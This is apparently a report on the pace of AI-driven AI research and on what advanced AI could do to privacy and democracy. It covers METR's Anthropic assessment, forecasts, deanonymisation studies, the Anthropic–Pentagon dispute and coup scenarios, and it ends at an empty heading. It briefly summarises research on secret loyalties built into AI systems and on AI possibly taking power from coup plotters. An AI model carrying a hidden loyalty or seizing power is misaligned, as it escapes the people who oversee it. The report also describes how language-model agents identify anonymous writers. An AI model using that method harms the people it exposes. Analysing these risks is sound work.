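Programmers can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks and allowed AI tools on about half. The developers expected the tools to save 24 per cent of their time and afterwards thought they had saved 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when the tools were allowed. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also reports this slowdown.

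Those tools are now old, and in February 2026 METR published later data in which developers from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Developers had begun to withhold some tasks from the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. This probably left some of the largest savings out of the estimate, and it makes an unbiased trial harder to run as the tools improve.

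AI companies mostly estimate how much AI speeds up their work by asking their staff. *wunan's shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites an Anthropic system card in which heavy users estimated how much AI had increased their output. The median estimate was twofold and the average was above threefold. One participant did not believe this and pointed to METR's trial. The trial is a fair reason to distrust the size of the estimate, but it doesn't show that the true gain is small, because the models have improved so much since then.

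Gains in coding shrink before they reach the finished product. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review all the code.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, discusses the same problem in connection with Anthropic's code output in the second quarter of 2026. In his model, if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise total code output only up to a limit. Someone who used to spend half the week coding could at most double their output, and only if the extra code is useful. A much larger rise means either that the bottleneck is not strict or that people are writing code they would not have bothered with before. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his model. A participant in the same discussion said they could test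 more product ideas in code but found good ones about as often as before.

The gain then shrinks again between research labour and AI progress. Suppose that coding becomes ten times as fast for researchers who spend half their time on it. By Amdahl's law, they get through their work 1.8 times as fast:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

In Davidson and Houlden's central case, 900 times as much research labour makes software progress only eight times as fast, because computing power stays the same. If smaller increases follow the same pattern, 1.8 times the labour makes software progress about 1.2 times as fast. Better software accounts for only about half of AI progress, so coding could become ten times as fast while overall AI progress becomes only about 10 per cent faster.

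### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the speed of the whole process in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined the company's benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

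Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind the estimate of two years' progress in one. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and that month, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

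Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but acknowledges that this figure is a guess. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted also had several plausible interpretations.

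AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because on the pattern used above for coding, it would take about 17 times as much research labour. Some of the gain may come from AI choosing better experiments, as in TasteVal, because this saves computing power as well as labour. Or the estimate may be too high. If the figure of 1.4 is closer to the truth, and AI is again responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.3 times as fast.

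### The companies' own thresholds

The safety frameworks of the three leading American AI companies each define levels for AI that automates or accelerates AI research. The definitions below come from the 2025 versions, though Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised theirs.

| Company | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025) | AI can fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company | AI could bring about two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year |
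| OpenAI (April 2025) | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | AI makes AI progress substantially faster, for example twice as fast as in 2020–2024 | AI can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at a similar cost |

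None of these levels requires AI to cross the smartest-human threshold. Some measure what AI can do in a particular job, and others measure how much faster progress becomes. An AI that greatly helped human researchers but could not replace any of them could meet the standard for speed without meeting the one for jobs.

When a model reaches a level, the company's main obligation is to protect it better against theft, since a thief could use it to speed up a rival's research. At Anthropic's lower level, the company must also make a case that the model will not cause serious harm by pursuing goals of its own. The most drastic requirement comes at OpenAI's higher level, where the company must stop developing the model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

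In 2025 the companies judged that their models had not reached these levels. Anthropic defended its view of the risk again in a February 2026 report, partly by citing a staff survey. METR (2026) thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion, because the survey was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic relied substantially on evidence it had not published.

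METR's later estimate suggests that this overlooked possibility has come close to happening, since a pace of 1.9 times is just short of the doubling in two of the definitions. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's definition counts effective compute, while METR used an index of benchmark scores. METR's starting period also began in 2024, when progress was already faster than before, so comparing with the earlier years in those definitions could well put Anthropic past a doubling. Whether that counts as reaching a level depends on how much of the speedup AI caused, which is the least certain number in METR's assessment.

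### Surveys on the years from human level to superintelligence

Researchers have asked AI experts about the gap between AGI and superintelligence for more than a decade. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They defined the starting point as AI that does most jobs at least as well as a typical person, which is close to this report's definition of AGI. They defined superintelligence as AI that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. This definition is narrower than the smartest-human threshold but more demanding within each profession, because the AI must be greatly better than any human.

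The median answers for the chance of superintelligence after human-level AI were:

| Group | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 10% | 75% |

So these experts thought a gap of under two years unlikely. The overall figure of 75 per cent is high in large part because 72 of the 170 replies came from people who attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, and they tended to believe in the project. The most-cited researchers were split equally on whether even thirty years would be enough.

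Katja Grace and colleagues put a similar question to several hundred researchers in 2016 and again in 2022. They started from a much higher threshold, machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of that point was 10 per cent in both surveys. Within thirty years, it was 50 per cent in 2016 and 60 per cent in 2022. AI that already outperforms workers at everything should be closer to that level than AI that equals a typical person at most jobs, yet the answers to the two questions hardly differed. This suggests that many respondents reacted to the general idea of human-level AI rather than the definition.

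Another way to estimate the gap is to subtract one forecast date from another. Müller and Bostrom report a poll of 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. The median respondent expected AI to pass an examination for nine-year-olds by 2030, pass a Turing test (imitating a person in conversation) by 2040, and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. The gap is therefore five years if human level means passing the Turing test, or fifteen if it means passing the school examination. The median respondent also expected the Turing test to be passed ten years after the school examination, but machines did not reach those milestones in that order.

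### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project now expects a much shorter gap. It works with a series of milestones, each with its own definition:

- **Automated Coder:** the company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coders.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.
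- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.
- **Superintelligence:** at virtually all cognitive tasks, AI is further ahead of the best humans than they are ahead of the median professional, by a factor of two.

The third milestone is almost the same as the smartest-human threshold, and it is the only one of the first three that requires ability outside AI research.

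In November 2026, the project brought its forecasts forward sharply because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent.

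The forecasters reached the new dates in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027, and one of how much Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. Extrapolating how productive staff say they have become gives mid-2028. The forecasters also ran their full model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027.

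This last method deserves caution because even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up that large by November. Either the world is in an unusual state that the model describes correctly, or the model is wrong. Keeping only the matching runs assumes that the model is right. The forecasters acknowledge this problem and looked for errors in the model, but reached no strong conclusions. They also found that the date moves later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

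The methods agree more closely than they would if their evidence were independent, because much of it comes from one company. METR's assessment, the staff estimates and the automation figures all concern Anthropic. If the speed-up from AI is 1.3 times rather than 1.7, the case for 2027 is much weaker.

If the forecasters are right, the gap between a Superhuman AI Researcher and AI that beats experts at virtually everything could be a matter of months. The gap between AGI and superintelligence could be longer, because AI could match a typical person at most cognitive tasks well before it could replace the world's best AI researchers. On a loose reading of "most", it may have done so already, which would make the gap longer even if superintelligence arrived on the same date.

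*AI 2027* placed the whole transition from automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the transition would stretch from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent.

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the project's model. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance that better research taste alone could sustain an explosion rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that taste improves as fast in research on thousands of chips as in their tasks on one.

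Outside the project, opinions in 2026 differ more on whether the trend will hold than on what it is. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he allows that the estimates could be wrong, that bottlenecks could appear or that the companies could stop. Genewein and colleagues think progress could continue without major obstacles until at least 2030, or could equally reach the natural limits of current methods by then. They add that when growth is exponential or faster, the uncertainty is so wide that a median date may be of little use for making decisions.

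### How good have the forecasts been?

Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

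Some forecasts were far too conservative. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have done so in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had also expected a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94 per cent by September.

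AI has surprised people most in mathematics, and forecasters did better elsewhere. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for that year were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40 per cent on FrontierMath, and models reached 40.7 per cent, but forecasters underestimated the score on a computer security test by 20 points. Forecasts for the coming year can evidently be quite good, but they go out of date quickly when progress is fast. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's January 2026 forecast of METR's time horizon already looked too low by early March.

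The boldest public predictions have erred in the other direction, by expecting too much too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of them and had settled five by September. The prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true, and the other four failed. One of the four was Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, which would have met the smartest-human threshold. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, but the other three misses all concerned work in the wider world: AI replacing radiologists, writing 90 per cent of code and joining the workforce as agents.

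Todd's own record has the same pattern. He greatly underestimated how fast test scores would rise, but correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on output or employment. His results are a good reason to take early dates for automated AI research seriously, including the AI Futures Project's, since *AI 2027* was one of the more accurate forecasts. They are much weaker evidence about the gap between AGI and superintelligence, because no forecast of that gap can be checked yet and the gap depends on the fields where AI is slowest, which benchmarks cover worst.

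## What the transition could do to privacy

A good private investigator can often identify the author of an anonymous post in an afternoon of searching online. AI that only matches the investigator's ability already threatens privacy, because it does the same work for a few dollars and can do it to millions of people. Much of the harm AI could do to privacy doesn't require superintelligence, though some dangers would grow a great deal if AI far exceeded human ability.

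### Identifying people from what they write

People reveal more than they intend when they write online. In *Beyond Memorization*, Robin Staab and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. The writer names no city, but this unusual way of turning across traffic points to Melbourne. The study tested language models on 520 Reddit profiles. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, correctly guessed attributes such as location, income and sex about 85 per cent of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labour. It was scored against answers supplied by people, so the study could not have shown it doing better than people.

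A writer's city and income do not by themselves reveal the writer's name. Older methods could identify people only from structured data, such as postcode, date of birth and sex, which together single out 87 per cent of Americans. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) identified people from ordinary prose. They collected 338 accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose owners had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a description of each person and let it search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 (67 per cent) and named the wrong person 25 times.

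In a larger test, researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000. One model summarised each account, a quick search picked the 100 most similar candidates, and stronger models chose one and rated their confidence. When the researchers set the confidence cutoff so that 99 per cent of accepted matches were right, the method found the right account for 45.1 per cent of the profiles, compared with 0.1 per cent for an older method.

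These figures overstate the danger to careful people, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide. The matching test also included only profiles that had a true match. If an attacker looks up 10,000 people and only 1,000 have an account on the forum, the same success rate would find about 450 of those 1,000. If the method also picks a wrong account for one in 200 of the other 9,000, that adds 45 mistakes, and about one match in ten is wrong instead of one in a hundred.

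A smaller test involved people whose identities really had been concealed. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The agent tried to identify 33 who had discussed their past research, and it seems to have named nine correctly and two wrongly. These numbers are uncertain because the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

None of this required superhuman skill. Lermen and colleagues agree with Staab that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, but far more cheaply. A superintelligence might notice clues that people miss, but it could not extract information that a text doesn't contain. Picking one person out of eight billion takes about 33 bits, and a single film review may supply only a few. In another test, on Reddit users who discussed films in two separate sets of forums, the method linked 3.1 per cent of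 those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### The falling price of attention

The security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance from spying. Surveillance records where people go, whom they talk to and what they buy, while spying records what they say. In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (Schneier on Security, 2023), he argues that phones and credit cards made mass surveillance cheap years ago, but spying stayed expensive because somebody had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them. AI can now summarise those conversations and sort them by topic.

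The cost of surveillance has fallen sharply before. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated that secretly following a suspect with five cars cost about $275 an hour, while using a GPS tracker for 28 days cost 36 cents an hour, about 770 times less. They quote Supreme Court Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Their figures include the cost of collecting location data but not the cost of reviewing it, which is the cost that AI reduces.

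Suppose a person says and writes 15,000 words a day. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute needs an hour to read them, which costs $50 at the rate Bankston and Soltani use for an FBI agent. A language model processes the same words as roughly 20,000 tokens, the word fragments developers charge for. At $1 per million tokens, that costs two cents, and many small models are cheaper.

| Reading everything that a million people say and write | Human analysts | Language model |
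|---|---|---|
| Cost per day | $50 million | $20,000 |
| Cost per year | About $18 billion | About $7 million |
| Analysts needed, at eight hours a day | 125,000 | None for the first reading |

The model is 2,500 times cheaper. If prices keep falling fivefold a year, the slowest rate Genewein and colleagues report, the daily bill will drop from $20,000 to $800 in two years. The example leaves out the cost of obtaining, transcribing and storing the words, and a careful analyst would understand some of them better than a small model does. But AI also looks much cheaper for a harder job where its cost has been measured. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 for each person their agent tried to identify. An investigator who needed four hours to do the same work would cost $200.

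People still have to act on what the model finds, and its mistakes take up their time. A model that wrongly flags one person in a thousand each day produces 1,000 daily false leads in a population of a million. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* warns that analysts may trust confident but mistaken output, especially if they expect more blame for ignoring a warning than for acting on a false one. As a result, people could be refused a visa or given a place on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge.

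A government could remove this limit too by automating punishment. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) describes systems that would notice someone littering or jaywalking, identify them by face recognition and fine them on the spot. According to the essay, people would become more cautious in general, including about the kinds of rule-breaking that have led to social progress. AI of average human ability is enough for such a system, so its arrival depends more on cameras, databases and political will than on when AI surpasses the best humans.

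### Encryption and software flaws

Encryption keeps many messages out of spies' reach, even if they have AI to read them. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two large prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a public number. Only the key's owner knows the primes. In September 2026, AI coding agents helped to break the public factoring record twice in 16 days. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number with Claude.

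The agents found no new mathematics. They adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used machines that would otherwise have been idle. The best known method for factoring a large number N takes work roughly proportional to

e^(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, the 896-bit number took about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one. A 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit number, which fits Weis's warning that many organisations with large fleets of graphics chips could now break one. Anyone who recorded messages protected only by such a key may soon be able to read them.

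Most websites use 2,048-bit keys or other methods. Breaking a 2,048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much work as the September record. If computing power per dollar keeps growing 1.5-fold a year and budgets keep growing 2.5-fold, more computing power alone would make this feasible in about 18 years, but budgets can't grow that fast for so long. Breaking these keys sooner would take a quantum computer or a much better algorithm.

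Superintelligence could matter to privacy because RSA encryption relies on the unproved assumption that factoring large numbers is hard. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly any program must solve certain logic problems, among AI's recent results. A refutation would not break RSA, but it would show that an unproved assumption can be wrong even when researchers have long treated it as safe.

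A spy can also get around the encryption. A phone has to decrypt a message to display it, so a flaw in the phone's software can expose the message however long the key is. AI already finds such flaws in large numbers, as OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel shows. The same ability helps defenders, who can search their own software first, but people whose devices no longer receive updates don't benefit.

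### Secrets that people give to AI companies

Private information can change hands without hacking if users have already given it to a company. Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. A buyer might acquire its users' conversations along with other assets, and 42 attorneys general objected to selling them, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said in its announcement of the result that user data would move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

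If an adult confided in one company's chatbot, another company may therefore soon have those conversations. This problem arose with chatbots that only had to be good enough company for people to talk to them. More capable AI would worsen it, because an assistant that manages someone's email, health and money needs access to all three. It would also make old conversations more valuable. Schneier notes that Google once used the contents of Gmail messages to choose advertisements, and he thinks it stopped because advertisers learned so little from keywords. That reason no longer applies if a model can understand the messages.

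### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

Bostrom has asked whether surveillance, described so far in this section as a danger, might become a necessary protection. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to un-invent a technology.

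His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from common materials. If one person in a million wanted to use it, 8,000 people would try, and even if the police stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 cities would be destroyed. The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of inventions will make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no world authority can solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, and some are destructive.

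Bostrom considers, as one remedy, a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear round the neck. AI would interpret the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to a human officer. He includes some protections, such as automatic blurring of intimate body parts and close monitoring of the officers. He does not claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and he recognises that such a system could serve a despot.

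Cost is a weaker objection than it looks. If the system raised one false alarm per person per year, officers worldwide would face about 22 million a day. At five minutes each, about 230,000 officers could handle them, and many countries have more police than that. Missed cases are a more serious objection, because the case for the system depends on there being a weapon so destructive that even a few failures would be intolerable. The system might also fail to restrain the governments that run it, which are well placed to build dangerous weapons themselves.

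The case for total monitoring also depends on there being nothing narrower to control. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can track without watching people at home. A dangerous virus might require made-to-order DNA, and the companies that sell it can check what customers order. Bostrom's example assumes that no such checkpoint exists. That is a good reason to look for checkpoints early, but it gives little reason to build the neck cameras before someone finds a technology that has none.

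The monitoring would not need superintelligence, since the AI only has to recognise suspicious activity. Superintelligence is more relevant to the vulnerable world hypothesis, because faster research would lead to new technologies sooner, including any dangerous ones. It might also produce defences sooner, and nobody knows whether the dangerous technologies or the defences would come first.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

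In 2026, Anthropic and the American government were in a dispute over how far a government may use AI to watch its own citizens. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

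Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could assemble these scattered, individually harmless records into a picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". Fox News reports in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for it.

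Both statements could be true, because the two sides defined mass domestic surveillance differently. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's definition does not count purchased data, which excludes a lot of data. In 2020, for example, journalists found that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite results under two different laws:

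- **California, 27 August.** The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a proper hearing. The court added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.
- **Washington, D.C., 25 September.** A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's separate label under a 2018 law by two votes to one. Stanciuc reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted over an essential contract term and not over Anthropic's views on regulation.

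On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court probably would, because it had reversed three major rulings in the government's favour since 2018. The case was still open in November.

The rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier, so neither settles whether the government may use AI to analyse data it has bought. The California court also found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms on the military's version of Claude and could not directly see how the military used it, which shows how little a contract can protect citizens. The appeals court pointed instead to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. At least one such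 case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version.

One company's refusal also can't keep the technology from a government that has other suppliers. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks. OpenAI says its deal bans mass domestic surveillance, but what the ban rules out again depends on what that phrase covers.

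### Legal limits and protective technology

American courts have restricted some kinds of tracking. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant before the government could make a phone company hand over seven days of location records. In June 2026 it extended this reasoning to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*. But agencies maintain that the rule doesn't apply to data they buy. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop them from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never took it up. In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, Scott (2026) urges Congress to act before agencies apply AI to this data and to the American communications that foreign intelligence programmes collect incidentally.

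Bankston and Soltani suggested that courts treat a surveillance technique as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper than before. They proposed this rule for location tracking, but it would easily cover a model that reads 2,500 times more cheaply than an analyst. They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary, and no court has to follow the rule. But a judge can apply it without deciding how intelligent the machine is.

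Technology can also protect privacy. *Differential privacy* adds a measured amount of random noise to a database's answers. If a hospital reports 1,003 cases of a disease instead of 1,000, researchers lose almost nothing, but nobody can tell whether a particular patient is in the total. Other methods let a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. An AI model can run on a user's phone, so that no company sees the conversation. It can also search an archive for one document and keep no record of the rest, which a human reviewer can't do. These methods only help if whoever holds the data chooses to use them. Removing names from text is much weaker protection, since Lermen and colleagues' agent identified people from text that had already had names removed.

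The philosopher Vincent Müller argues in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the main privacy problem is ordinary commercial data collection. Companies gather and trade personal data in secret, he says, and people can't enforce their rights because they first have to identify the responsible company and then find a court willing to hear the case. He wrote this before ChatGPT existed. The prayer-app data and the Character.AI conversations support him, because in both cases the exposure began when a company collected the data.

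His emphasis is compatible with worry about more capable AI. A company that stores location records today can have a much better model analyse them in ten years, and the people in those records can't change where they went. A limit on collecting or keeping such records also protects people against that later model, whether or not anyone can predict when it will arrive.

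## What the transition could do to democracy

Surveillance can show a government who its opponents are, but the government still needs people to arrest them, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners seized power in Moscow and wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

AI could weaken democracy by taking over the work of such people. It could also make governments and companies less dependent on citizens in general, persuade voters on a huge scale, or change the world faster than elections and courts can respond. Only some of these dangers depend on superintelligence.

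### Power without cooperation

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), an essay for the Journal of Democracy, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that governments could use AI-driven surveillance, policing and weapons to strengthen their hold on power. He wrote that if a few individuals controlled superhuman AI, they would have more power than anyone in history. He added that dictators are especially likely to misuse dangerous AI because nobody around them can correct their mistakes and they care more about staying in power than about risks to the population.

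Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that otherwise seem to work normally.
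- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, designing weapons or breaking into computers.

A simple calculation shows why it matters how many people a plot needs. Suppose every participant has a 1 per cent chance of refusing or giving the plot away. With 1,000 participants, the chance that nobody does is

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. With ten participants and machines to do the rest, it is 90 per cent. Real soldiers don't decide independently, since many wait to see which side is winning. But a plot that needs only ten people gives far fewer people the chance to stop it.

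A loyal AI workforce could do the jobs of police officers, soldiers and clerks well enough without being superintelligent, though much of the work would also require drones or robots. Exclusive access to AI becomes more dangerous as AI advances, because a group with the only superintelligence might overpower an army that still had all its soldiers. An intelligence explosion could give one company such a lead before outsiders noticed.

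The case for this danger rests on history and reasoning because there is no example of such a coup to study. Replacing an army would take years, and a legislature could insist on human officers while it still had the power. AI systems can also refuse orders, as Claude has done with some government users. But that protection depends on who trains the system, and a government could train its own. The plotters would also risk losing power to the AI, since a system capable of running a country might not need them.

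Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers test their models for secret loyalties, train them not to help with coups, and give several independent bodies access to the most powerful systems. Their advice is useful even if coups remain unlikely, because a secret loyalty would be much harder to remove once an army depended on the system.

### Gradual loss of influence

Citizens could also lose power without any plot or sudden jump in AI's abilities, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment*. People influence states and economies deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also just by being needed. A government that depends on skilled workers for taxes has a reason to educate them, and one that depends on conscripts has a reason to keep them reasonably content.

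If AI does the work more cheaply, that reason weakens. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't, and the winners can spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion. This makes it harder for voters to protect their position politically. Eventually, people might be unable to command resources or affect decisions at all.

In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays 60 of them to workers. If AI then makes the economy ten times as large while their share falls to 10 per cent, workers receive 100 units, two-thirds more than before. But a government that taxes all income at the same rate now gets 10 per cent of its revenue from them, down from 60 per cent.

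Kulveit and colleagues call such an outcome relative disempowerment. It could look like a success, with less crime and better public services, while elections mattered less and less. In what they call absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

Their main evidence from politics is the *rentier state*, a country funded by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes on its people. Governments of such countries tend to be less responsive to citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners also complicate it, since they do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians court them because they vote. But pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work, so their influence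 might not survive if nobody's work were needed.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks people would organise, resist and fight over AI, and that this could slow the process, reverse it or send it in an unexpected direction. He also expects the belief that superintelligence is coming to cause major upheaval before any threshold is reached. Just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to, people's expectations of AI might shake a society.

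He is right that resistance deserves more attention, though Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that pressure from companies could undermine attempts to resist through politics or culture. Neither side has measured how strong resistance would be. Resistance would probably work best early, while workers can still stop production by striking.

This danger requires AI that is good and cheap enough to replace most workers, but not AI that outperforms the best of them. Carvalho (2025) similarly describes a case he considers unlikely but extreme, in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions without exceeding human level. He compares the result to what colonialism did to indigenous societies.

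### Can AI change how people vote?

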